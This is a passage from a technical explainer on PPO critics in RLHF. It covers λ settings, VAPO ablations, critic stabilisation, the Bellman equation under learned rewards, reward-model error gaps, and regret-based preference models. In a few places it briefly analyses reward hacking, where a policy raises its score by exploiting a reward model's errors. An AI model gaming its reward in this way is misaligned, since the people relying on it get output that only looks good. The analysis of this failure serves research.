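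| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | Hou and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

At α = 1.5, the policy is already close to using no bootstrapping (λ = 1). In simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that the two settings' scores differed by at most 0.004 at every batch size.

*VAPO* combines the length rule with critic pretraining, separate values of λ and four other changes to PPO. Yue and colleagues removed one change at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, again with Qwen2.5-32B and checked answers.

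| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| *VAPO* without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without the higher upper clip | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without the extra imitation loss on correct answers | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Full *VAPO* | 60 |

Of the three changes that concern the critic, two had the largest effects of all the changes. Without pretraining, the run collapsed as ordinary PPO did. Without separate λ values, the score fell by 27 points. Yue and colleagues attribute this loss to the fading of the score, which suggests that both networks then used a λ below 1. If so, this result is better evidence for training the critic at λ = 1 than the ablation in VC-PPO. The individual losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55,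 so the changes depend on one another and no single loss measures what that change would add to ordinary PPO. The full recipe reached 60 to 61 in each of three repeated runs.

The *VAPO* recipe quickly collapsed when Hou and colleagues updated the policy as soon as responses arrived, which meant that parts of a response could come from older versions of the policy. Their own recipe pretrained the critic on more data, updated it twice for each policy update and froze its attention layers to help it keep up with the policy. It also kept the critic's λ at 1. The two recipes differ in so many ways that the collapse can't be attributed to the smaller α. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on this method, still treats the errors of a critic that hasn't learned to predict returns as its central problem.

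### Making the critic safer to rely on

Qi and colleagues tested which parts of a standard recipe make critic errors dangerous. They took 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve and trained the model on them for 1,500 iterations. A sound training method should reach a reward of nearly 100% on these problems, and if it fails, the cause is the method and not the difficulty of the problems. They started from PPO with λ = 1 and changed one part at a time, keeping each earlier change unless they say otherwise. They also measured accuracy on AIME 2025 to check performance on problems outside the training set.

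With λ = 1, which ruled out bias from the critic, PPO's reward still rose and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues first changed the clip, replacing the limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability, so that a rare token can gain as much probability as a common one. This made training stable, but it became unstable again when they lowered λ to 0.99. They kept λ at 0.99 as a stress test for the next steps, because a recipe that is stable there must be limiting the damage from critic errors.

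The second change bounded the critic's predictions. An ordinary output layer can produce any number, and during the stress test the critic predicted returns well outside the possible range of 0 to 1. If the reward always lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, so does its expectation. Qi and colleagues therefore passed the output $z$ through a curve that never leaves this range:

$$V(s) = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z(s)\Big)$$

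With a range of 0 to 1, an output of 3 becomes 0.90 and an output of 30 becomes 0.99. The training reward now approached 100% at λ = 0.99.

Third, they trained the critic on the observed score, following VC-PPO, and kept λ at 0.99 for the policy. The reward became steadier and rose faster. Before this change, the critic had appeared to fit its targets almost perfectly only because they contained its own earlier predictions.

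The fourth change was to stop normalising the advantages. As the policy starts to solve nearly every problem, the advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. Normalisation prevents this because it divides the advantages by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation falls to 0.02, every advantage is multiplied by 50, including its estimation noise. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025 was better.

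The fifth change gave the critic the reference answer, which the policy couldn't see. The critic predicted returns more accurately and the training reward rose faster, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting on such a small set. For the final step, Qi and colleagues left the answer out again and compared three settings of the policy's λ. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 then clearly declined. Setting λ = 1 avoided this decline but slowed training. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

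On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the bound also slowed training and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Restoring normalisation did only modest harm, perhaps because the policy was still far from solving all the problems.

Another experiment is closer to RLHF. A frozen 4-billion-parameter language model scored responses to open-ended prompts against a written rubric for each prompt, and a policy of the same size trained on those scores. The new recipe learned faster than both a group baseline and an older critic recipe. The group baseline eventually caught up, while the older critic recipe finished slightly lower. Giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy. The scoring model could make mistakes, but it applied explicit criteria on a known scale, whereas an ordinary reward model uses only preferences learned from comparisons.

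### Which steps carry over to a reward model

Bounding the predictions requires a known reward range, which Qi and colleagues list as a limitation. An ordinary reward model can output any number, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine even the average level. Clipping the normalised scores would create a range, but if the KL penalty is part of the reward, the return also includes a sum of log-ratios that has no fixed limit, so the penalty would have to move into the policy's loss. Taking the range from the scores seen so far would be risky, because the policy may later earn scores outside it, which the critic could not predict.

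Giving the critic privileged information requires an answer or a rubric that defines the reward, and a reward model trained on comparisons provides neither.

The other steps don't need a known range. With a KL penalty in the reward, the critic's target changes from token to token, but it can still be the observed return. Raw advantages scale with the reward model's scores, so normalising the scores first is sensible. The new clip and the length-adaptive λ can stay as they are. No one has yet tested any of these steps with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

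### Setting the two values

The following procedure starts with the choice that is least exposed to critic error and adds bootstrapping only if it helps.

1. Set the critic's λ to 1. The support comes mainly from checkable answers, in *VAPO*, and in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. With learned rewards, the vanilla policy gradient runs in *Back to Basics* also trained the critic on observed returns and did better than PPO, but they differed from PPO in other ways too.

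2. Pretrain the critic on responses from the frozen policy, and stop when its predictions for fresh responses no longer improve. This advice has some support from both kinds of reward. Zheng and colleagues found that it made training with a reward model more stable, and it prevented the collapse on checkable answers in VC-PPO and *VAPO*. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up on their 1,460 problems, so it may not always be necessary.

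3. Begin with a policy λ of 1. In the sweep with learned rewards by Ahmadian and colleagues, this gave the highest reward, and it worked for Hu and colleagues with checkable answers. It also provides a reference run in which critic errors can't bias the policy.

4. If training is slow or noisy, try a policy λ slightly below 1. For responses of around 100 tokens, 0.99 leaves the final score a weight of 0.37 at the first token. For long responses or widely varying lengths, use $1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ with α between 0.4 and 1.5. Only experiments with checkable answers and the rubric judge support values in this range. With rewards learned from human comparisons, the λ sweep in *Back to Basics* tested nothing between 0.95 and 1, and 0.95 did worse than 1.

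5. Keep the lower λ only if it improves the responses in an independent evaluation at a similar KL divergence from the reference model, preferably over several runs. With checkable answers, a higher reward means more correct answers. With a reward model, it may also mean that the policy has become better at exploiting the model's errors. Repeat the comparison after a large change in batch size, because larger batches average out more noise and leave less reason to bootstrap.

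## Does the Bellman equation hold for a learned reward?

The Bellman equation holds for a learned reward as long as the reward model is frozen. For a fixed policy, it holds for any fixed function that assigns a reward to each state and action, whether that function was written by hand or trained on human comparisons. With a reward model, the value that solves the equation is the average score the reward model will give the policy's responses, minus any KL penalty. This may differ from the score people think the responses deserve.

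The Bellman equation holds for a learned reward because its derivation used only the definition of return and a grouping of responses by their next token, neither of which depends on where the rewards come from. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the equation for a given policy and reward and shows that it has exactly one solution. Because a response has a maximum length, the rewards at the last position determine the values there, which then determine the values one position earlier, and so on back to the prompt.

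*Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equation when the reward comes from a rule that checks final answers. Replacing that rule with a frozen reward model would change the numbers in the equation but not its form.

### The gap between the two values

Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for a complete response and $r^*(x,y)$ the score it deserves. Theory commonly assumes that a deserved score exists. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, for instance, describe human choices by a Bradley–Terry model with a ground-truth reward. Take one policy, with the same KL penalty and $\gamma = 1$ in both cases, and let $D(s)$ be the difference between its two values at the text $s$:

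$$D(s) = V^\pi_{\hat r}(s) - V^\pi_{r^*}(s)$$

Each value satisfies its own Bellman equation. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the KL penalties and leaves

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\,u(s,a) + D(s')\,\big], \qquad u(s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y) & \text{if } a \text{ ends the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is another Bellman equation, with the reward model's error as its reward. Its only solution is the expected return under that reward:

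$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y) \mid s\,\big]$$

The gap at any prefix is therefore the reward model's average error over the policy's ways of finishing it.

The result is a special case of the simulation lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses to compare one policy's value in two decision processes. The exact version in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) has two more terms, for errors in the starting states and in the transitions. Both are zero here because the prompts are the same and appending a token is deterministic. The classic bound, given in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), multiplies the largest one-step reward error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is infinite at $\gamma = 1$ because the bound allows for an error at every step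 of an endless episode. But a reward model scores each response only once, so the gap can't exceed its largest error on a complete response.

In this example, the first token is *a* or *b* with equal probability, and each has two equally likely endings. The reward model scores the endings of *a* at 1.0 and 0.6, and those of *b* at 0.7 and 0.5. There is no KL penalty. Suppose the score of 1.0 should be 0.2 and the other three scores are right.

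| Text so far | Value under learned scores | Value under deserved scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After *a* | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After *b* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The error of 0.8 affects half the endings of *a* and a quarter of all responses, so it raises the value after *a* by 0.4 and the prompt's value by 0.2. Under the learned scores, the advantage of *a* is 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, so PPO makes *a* more likely, even though it is the worse token and its advantage under the deserved scores is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The learned values still satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, because the values after *a* and *b* are the averages of their endings' learned scores, and the prompt's value is the average of 0.8 and 0.6.

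Suppose training raises the probabilities of *a* and its overrated ending to 90% each. The prompt's learned value rises from 0.7 to 0.92, while its value under the deserved scores falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The new learned values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so checking the equation would not reveal the problem.

More generally, the error in a non-final token's advantage is $D(s') - D(s)$, the change in the gap. Reward errors therefore do harm when they favour some continuations of a prompt over others, but not when every response shares the same error. Errors that cancel on average can still do harm. If the reward model also underrated the other ending of *a* by 0.8, the value after *a* would be right, but PPO would still push the policy towards the overrated ending.

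The average in $D(s)$ is over the current policy's responses, not over the responses people compared. A reward model can do well on the comparison data and still make large errors on the responses the policy produces. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) bounds the gap by the average absolute error at the states the policy visits. It treats reward hacking in RLHF as one case of a policy exploiting a learned substitute for the real task. The experiments use learned simulators of physical systems rather than reward models, but they illustrate why overall accuracy can mislead. On a pendulum task, collecting data where the simulator was most wrong raised its average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut its error in the sensitive region from 0.178 to 0.081.

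Ideally, the method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) would predict the expected true reward from each prefix. Nobody observes that reward, so the method uses the reward model's final score instead, which Nikulkov justifies by assuming that the score is unbiased. Predictions of the score and of the true reward agree at every prefix only if $D(s)$ is always zero, which is a strong assumption once a policy is being trained to raise the score.

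### Defining, training and optimising

The Bellman equation defines what the critic should predict, but PPO can train the critic without using it. If the critic's λ is 1, its target is the observed return, and training is ordinary regression. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic approaches the expected return, which satisfies the equation. When λ is below 1, the target replaces some of the later rewards with the critic's own predictions. By the Bellman equation, this replacement leaves the average target unchanged if the value function is exact. The same reasoning applies to the λ used to estimate the policy's advantages.

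*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* says that methods that learn action values bootstrap as part of iterative policy evaluation, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, whereas PPO bootstraps only to reduce variance, though this adds bias. The paper also proves that its own action-value updates match those of a modified PPO, and suggests that PPO's bootstrapping can therefore be seen as an implicit form of policy evaluation. The modified PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty between successive policies and changes the critic's target, so the proof doesn't apply directly to ordinary PPO.

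PPO also never solves the Bellman optimality equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big]$$

In the two-branch example, the optimal value of the prompt under the learned scores is 1.0, because the best policy always chooses *a* and its overrated ending. The critic's target is 0.7, the average for the policy that generated the batch. PPO uses that average to improve the policy, then evaluates the new policy. A KL penalty replaces the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with a smoothed maximum. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses this smoothed form to analyse training directly on preferences.

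Song and colleagues use the fixed-policy equation in another way, to remove the critic. When the only reward comes at the end, each token's advantage is the change in value it causes, and the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = R(x,y) - V^\pi(x)$$

For the response that begins with *a* and scores 1.0, the two advantages are 0.1 and 0.2. Their sum equals the final reward minus the prompt's value, 1.0 − 0.7, so calculating it doesn't require values for partial responses. Song and colleagues use this to replace a policy update that needs every token's advantage with one that needs only the final reward and the prompt's value. The average reward of several responses to the prompt gives an estimate of that value. They prove that the two versions have the same optimal policy.

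Their practical loss, however, is an approximation that gives every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO does, and changes only the weight applied to each token. The method scored 50.5% on three years of AIME problems, 3.1 to 11.0 percentage points above four other critic-free methods. These results support the new weight but don't show that the method recovers individual tokens' advantages. The identity would also hold for a frozen reward model.

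### Steps that can break the condition

Practical RLHF code changes the reward in several ways before the critic trains on it. The Bellman equation still holds after a change if the expected reward remains a fixed function of the text so far and the next token.

| Step | Does the equation hold? |
|---|---|
| KL penalty in the reward | Within one iteration |
| Whitening by batch statistics | Approximately, within one iteration; not if minibatches are whitened separately |
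| Retraining the reward model | Between retrainings, but not across one |
| Scoring relative to other samples | Within one iteration, for the average score |
| A judge whose scores vary at random | Exactly, for the judge's average score |
| Truncation at a fixed length | Exactly, if the cut-off counts as an ending |

The KL penalty changes whenever the policy does, but PPO keeps it fixed while training on a batch. For the policy that generated the batch, the penalty is a fixed function of the text so far and the next token, so the Bellman equation holds exactly. Updating the policy would change the equation even without the penalty, because the equation averages over the policy's token probabilities. With the penalty, the reward changes too, and the critic has to adjust to both changes.

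Suppose the policy in the example raises the probability of *a* from 50% to 90%, while the reference model stays at 50% and β is 0.1. The change in probabilities alone would raise the prompt's value from 0.70 to 0.78. The average penalty on the first token is 0.1 × (0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 0.037, which reduces the new value to 0.743.

Whitening subtracts the mean reward $m$ from every token's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The subtraction lowers the total reward of a $T$-token response by $mT$, and lowers the value at a prefix by $m$ times the expected number of tokens left. The critic then has to predict length as well as quality, and a different response can end up with the highest return. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token response with a score of 1.0 and a 20-token response with a score of 1.2, and there is no KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 2.2/30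 ≈ 0.073, so subtracting it changes the totals to 0.27 and −0.27, and the lower-scoring response now has the higher return. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore the order, and in this batch neither does adding the mean back afterwards.

If $m$ and the standard deviation were fixed numbers, the Bellman equation would hold exactly for the whitened rewards. But both are computed from the batch, so each token's reward depends on unrelated responses. This dependence is small in a large batch, but the statistics still change from one batch to the next. OpenAI's 2019 code, as Huang and colleagues describe it, whitens each minibatch separately and shuffles the batch before each pass. With more than one minibatch, the same token can get a different reward on each pass, so the reward function isn't fixed even within one iteration. Huang and colleagues used a single minibatch in their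 reproduction, so their whitened rewards stayed the same on every pass.

Retraining the reward model changes the Bellman equation, but the critic's predictions still fit the old one at first. Suppose retraining corrects the overrated ending in the example from 1.0 to 0.2. The critic still predicts 0.7 for the prompt, 0.8 after *a* and 0.6 after *b*. At λ = 0, the advantage of *a* is therefore still +0.1, and PPO keeps favouring *a* until the critic has learned the new scores. At λ = 1, the advantage uses the new rewards, which average 0.4 after *a* and 0.6 after *b*. The average advantage is then 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for *a* and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for *b*. Both are too low because the baseline is out of date, but *b* is correctly ahead by 0.2.

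Retraining the reward model is still worthwhile if it reduces the error in the scores. Dann and colleagues describe a loop in which people judge responses from the latest policy and the reward model trains on those judgements too. This targets the errors that contribute to $D(s)$. The critic can then train on the new scores for a few batches before policy training resumes.

**Scores relative to other samples.** Some methods score a response by comparing it with others from the same policy. The text alone then doesn't determine the reward, but its average over the other samples does. Suppose the reward is the score minus the mean of a group of $G$ independent responses, including the one being scored. For the current policy, the value of a prefix becomes

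$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\big(V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(x)\big)$$

With four responses, the value after *a* in the example is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. These values satisfy the equation for the current policy, but the prompt's value is always zero, however good the policy becomes. Similarly, if the reward is 1 for beating another response from the same policy, 0 for losing and 0.5 for a tie, the prompt's value is always 0.5. Comparing each response with a fixed set of reference responses instead lets the prompt's value change with the policy, and the equation then holds exactly.

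**Random judges.** A language model acting as a judge may score the same response 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest. Value depends only on the expected reward, so this judge produces the same values as one that always gives 0.7. Dann and colleagues make the same substitution. The observed scores still have a variance of 0.21, and no critic can predict that variation. The equation also requires the judge's behaviour to stay the same during the run. If a provider updates the judge partway through, this has the same effect as retraining a reward model.

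The Bellman equation holds exactly for responses truncated at a fixed limit if the run treats the cut-off as an ending, with whatever penalty it applies. This works because the state contains every token generated so far, which shows how close the response is to the limit. If the code bootstraps at the cut-off instead, the values are those of a task with no limit. If the limit changes during the run, the same prefix can have a different value before and after the change.

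An unusual scoring rule doesn't by itself invalidate the Bellman equation. Under the full-stop rule in OpenAI's 2019 code, for instance, the score is still a fixed function of the 24 sampled tokens, so the equation holds.

### Adding a constant to every score

The comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Freezing the reward model fixes these constants, so the critic can learn them. Until it does, their effect on the advantages depends on λ.

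If every score rises by 2 while the critic's predictions stay the same, only the last token's TD error changes. The advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens therefore rises by $2\lambda^{T-t}$ when $\gamma = 1$. These are the new advantages for the four-token response from earlier sections, with the old ones in brackets.

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (0.05) | 1.92 (0.21) | 2.24 (0.24) |
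| 2 | −0.18 (−0.18) | 1.97 (0.16) | 2.19 (0.19) |
| 3 | 0.20 (0.20) | 2.26 (0.36) | 2.37 (0.37) |
| 4 | 2.17 (0.17) | 2.17 (0.17) | 2.17 (0.17) |

If the scores rise by 2 and the critic has not adjusted, every advantage rises by 2 at λ = 1. The shift is the same whichever token the policy chooses, so it adds noise but no bias. At λ = 0 only the last advantage rises, which is more harmful. A token that ends the response has its advantage raised by 2, while a token that continues it gets no increase, so PPO trains the policy to stop early. At λ = 0.95, ending now adds 2 to the current token's advantage, while continuing for another 20 tokens adds 0.72. If the scores fell by 2 instead, PPO would train the policy to keep writing.

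If the critic's own λ is 1, its targets rise by 2 at every position immediately, whereas at λ = 0 only the last token's target rises at first, and the increase spreads back to earlier tokens as the critic updates its value estimates.

Normalising the scores doesn't remove constants that differ between prompts. If the reward model adds 2 on one prompt and subtracts 2 on another, a critic that starts by predicting 0 is wrong by 2 on both. A group baseline removes each prompt's constant immediately, because the scores of all responses in the group include the same constant.

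### Analytic rewards

Most of these complications also occur when a written rule provides the reward. A KL penalty, batch whitening, group-relative scores and truncation affect the Bellman equation in the same way, because none of them depends on how the original score was produced. The value gap also has the same form. If a checker makes errors, such as marking a correct answer wrong because of its format, $D(s)$ is the checker's average error over the policy's responses.

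Unlike a learned reward, an analytic reward has no undetermined constant for each prompt, and its rule usually stays the same throughout a run. Song and colleagues can also assume that every reward lies between −1 and 1. These properties make the critic's task easier, but the Bellman equation doesn't require any of them.

### Why some error always remains

An actual critic satisfies the equation only approximately under either kind of reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the Bellman residual of a critic $V_\phi$ at a state is

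$$\rho(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\,r(s,a) + V_\phi(s')\,\big] - V_\phi(s)$$

This is the average TD error over the policy's choices, which is zero for an exact critic. A real critic uses one set of weights for every prefix, learns from a limited number of responses, and tracks a policy that keeps changing.

Small residuals don't guarantee accurate values. The same subtraction as before gives

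$$V^\pi(s) - V_\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \rho(s_k) \;\Big|\; s_t = s\Big]$$

so residuals with the same sign add up. A residual of 0.002 at each of 500 tokens makes the first prediction wrong by 1, which is a full standard deviation if the scores have been normalised.

Minimising the squared TD errors directly would not solve this. Nikulkov shows that if the gradient also flows through the next prediction, the squared errors are smallest when each prediction is the average of the previous prediction and the expected next one. In the two-branch example, the predictions after *a* and *b* would be 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, which halves the advantage of *a*. Holding the next prediction fixed during each update, as PPO does with its targets, avoids this.

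Nikulkov's experiments measure how well a network can learn values from preference data. Given only the first half of each response in a pair, seven ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 48% to 60% of the time. Nikulkov then trained the outputs at earlier positions to match both the final score and the output at the next position. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. The remaining errors in the intermediate outputs were still correlated with information in the text, so these outputs weren't exact expectations of the final score.

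They are also expectations over the continuations in the dataset rather than those of the policy being trained, so strictly they correspond to a different Bellman equation. Nikulkov nevertheless reports that a frozen model of this kind worked as PPO's critic.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement than zero residuals everywhere. It groups states by predicted value and requires the residuals in each group to average zero. A critic that predicts 0.7 for the prompt and still predicts 0.7 after either *a* or *b* meets this requirement, because the residuals of +0.1 after *a* and −0.1 after *b* cancel. Yet at λ = 0 this critic gives both first tokens an advantage of zero, so the policy can't learn which is better. At λ = 1 the observed scores still give *a* an average advantage of +0.1.

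The paper also points out that any set of predictions satisfies the Bellman equation exactly if the reward equals the current prediction minus the discounted expected next prediction. The critic that predicts 0.7 everywhere would be exact for a reward model that scored both endings of *a* 0.1 lower and both endings of *b* 0.1 higher. A residual therefore measures only how well the critic agrees with the rewards it received.

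## Whether preferences measure reward or advantage

The Bradley–Terry loss assumes that people prefer whichever response has the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. These criteria can favour different choices when people compare short segments of behaviour, as they did in early work on games and robots. Suppose an agent in a grid world receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts an even split, although most people would probably prefer the first.

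Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the state and action values under the best possible policy. The optimal advantage, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, is zero for the best action and negative for every other. PPO's advantage is different because it compares an action with the current policy's average choice, so it can be positive. The regret of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. If transitions are deterministic, the values at intermediate states cancel, and a segment of $n$ steps has

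$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big]$$

The regret model replaces total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret. In the example, the agent that walks away wastes two moves and needs two more to return, so its regret is 4. The other agent's regret is 0, so the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer that agent.

### Evidence from a delivery game

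Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gave a penalty of 50, and each move gave a small penalty that depended on the road. They recruited people online, taught them the rewards as dollar amounts, and let them practise. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

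On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the total-reward model typically assigned a probability of 54% to the choice people made and the regret model 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The regret model predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the agent's position more.

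The researchers then learned reward functions from subsets of the data and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often than the total-reward model. The researchers had collected part of the data to help the total-reward model. Without that part, the total-reward model performed worse than random behaviour.

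They also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret determine the set of optimal policies, whereas preferences generated by total reward may not. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy. If the constant turned the cost of 1 per move into a bonus of 1, the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

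The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. This was fairly hard in the game, but the players had learned the exact reward function. People judging a chatbot's medical advice, for instance, may not know what the best answer would have been.

### Summing an advantage as if it were a reward

If preferences follow regret but training assumes they follow total reward, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage $A^*$, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then sums it as if it were reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked how much harm this does in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

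Using an exact $A^*$ as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In every state, the best action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so a policy reaches the highest possible total, 0, only by always choosing a best action. Learning can also be faster, because the immediate reward shows which action is best. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward. However, this training is unnecessary with an exact $A^*$, since an agent can simply choose the action with the highest $A^*$.

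Using an estimated $A^*$ as the reward can cause trouble if its highest value in some states isn't 0. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, for example, the agent may repeat a loop of best actions forever, collecting a small reward at each step. If the estimates are too low, the agent may end the episode early to avoid further losses. Choosing the action with the highest estimate avoids both problems, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change the ranking.

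Knox and colleagues predicted that the most rewarding loop would determine whether summing the estimates helped or hurt. In 1,080 runs across 90 grid worlds, summing changed performance in only 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. Extending the training segments past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps brought the highest estimates closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias.

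Text generation cannot return to an earlier state, because each state contains all the earlier tokens. A constant error $c$ per token would therefore make a policy write too much or too little, rather than loop. Comparisons of complete responses can limit this error. If the responses have $N$ and $M$ tokens, the error changes the predicted difference between them by $c(N-M)$, so it cancels only when they are equally long.

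### Complete responses and conversations

The two models make the same prediction for ordinary RLHF comparisons. Both responses start from the same prompt, each token leads to a known next state, and the value after the end is zero. With no KL penalty,

$$\text{regret}(y_l) - \text{regret}(y_w) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

because $V^*(x)$ cancels. In the earlier two-branch example, the four responses score 1.0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The best possible score is 1.0, so their regrets are 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, with exactly the same gaps. No number of comparisons between complete responses to one prompt could show which model is right, so the results from the delivery game aren't evidence against an ordinary reward model.

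The distinction between reward and advantage could matter if people compared unfinished responses, such as two partial proofs. A rater might prefer the one that leaves the solver in a better position to finish, even if neither has received any reward yet.

The distinction between reward and advantage could also matter in conversations. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* treats each complete reply as one action and the user's answer as part of the next state. A clarifying question may help little by itself but lead to a much better answer later. If raters take this into account, their preferences reflect the advantage of a reply, and maximising the score of each reply separately is the right policy. If they judge only the immediate benefit, that policy neglects the rest of the conversation. The training code is the same in both cases, and the paper has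 no language-model experiment that tests which one holds.

Summing the scores over several turns would be riskier. Comparisons leave an added constant undetermined in the scores for each prompt, and each new user message in a conversation creates a new prompt. A policy could then increase its total score by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

### Optimal values under a KL penalty

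Regret compares each action with the best available one. RLHF also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, so the best policy is usually a compromise that gives several tokens some probability. Let $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s')$, where $r$ contains the score but not the KL penalty. At each state, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big]$$

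To find it, define

$$Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the second definition gives $Q^* = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the quantity to maximise turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

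The last sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z(s)$. This gives the two softened optimality equations:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

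By the second equation, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model is an optimal advantage. It can be positive, unlike the optimal advantage without a penalty, because the penalty puts $V^*$ below the value of the best token.

If the reference model in the two-branch example gives each choice a probability of 50% and $\beta = 0.2$, the softened values are 0.887 after *a*, 0.624 after *b* and 0.796 for the prompt. The optimal policy then chooses *a* 79% of the time. The prompt's value lies between the reference model's average score of 0.7 and the best score of 1.0. It approaches 1.0 as $\beta$ falls towards zero and 0.7 as $\beta$ grows.

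| Response | Score | β × log-ratio, first token | β × log-ratio, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, first ending | 1.0 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.204 |
| *a*, second ending | 0.6 | 0.091 | −0.287 | −0.196 |
| *b*, first ending | 0.7 | −0.172 | 0.076 | −0.096 |
| *b*, second ending | 0.5 | −0.172 | −0.124 | −0.296 |

Each sum is the score minus 0.796, the value of the prompt.

### How direct preference optimisation avoids a critic

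The same result holds for a response of any length. Replacing $Q^*$ with $r + V^*(s')$ and adding up the tokens makes every intermediate value cancel:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big] = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

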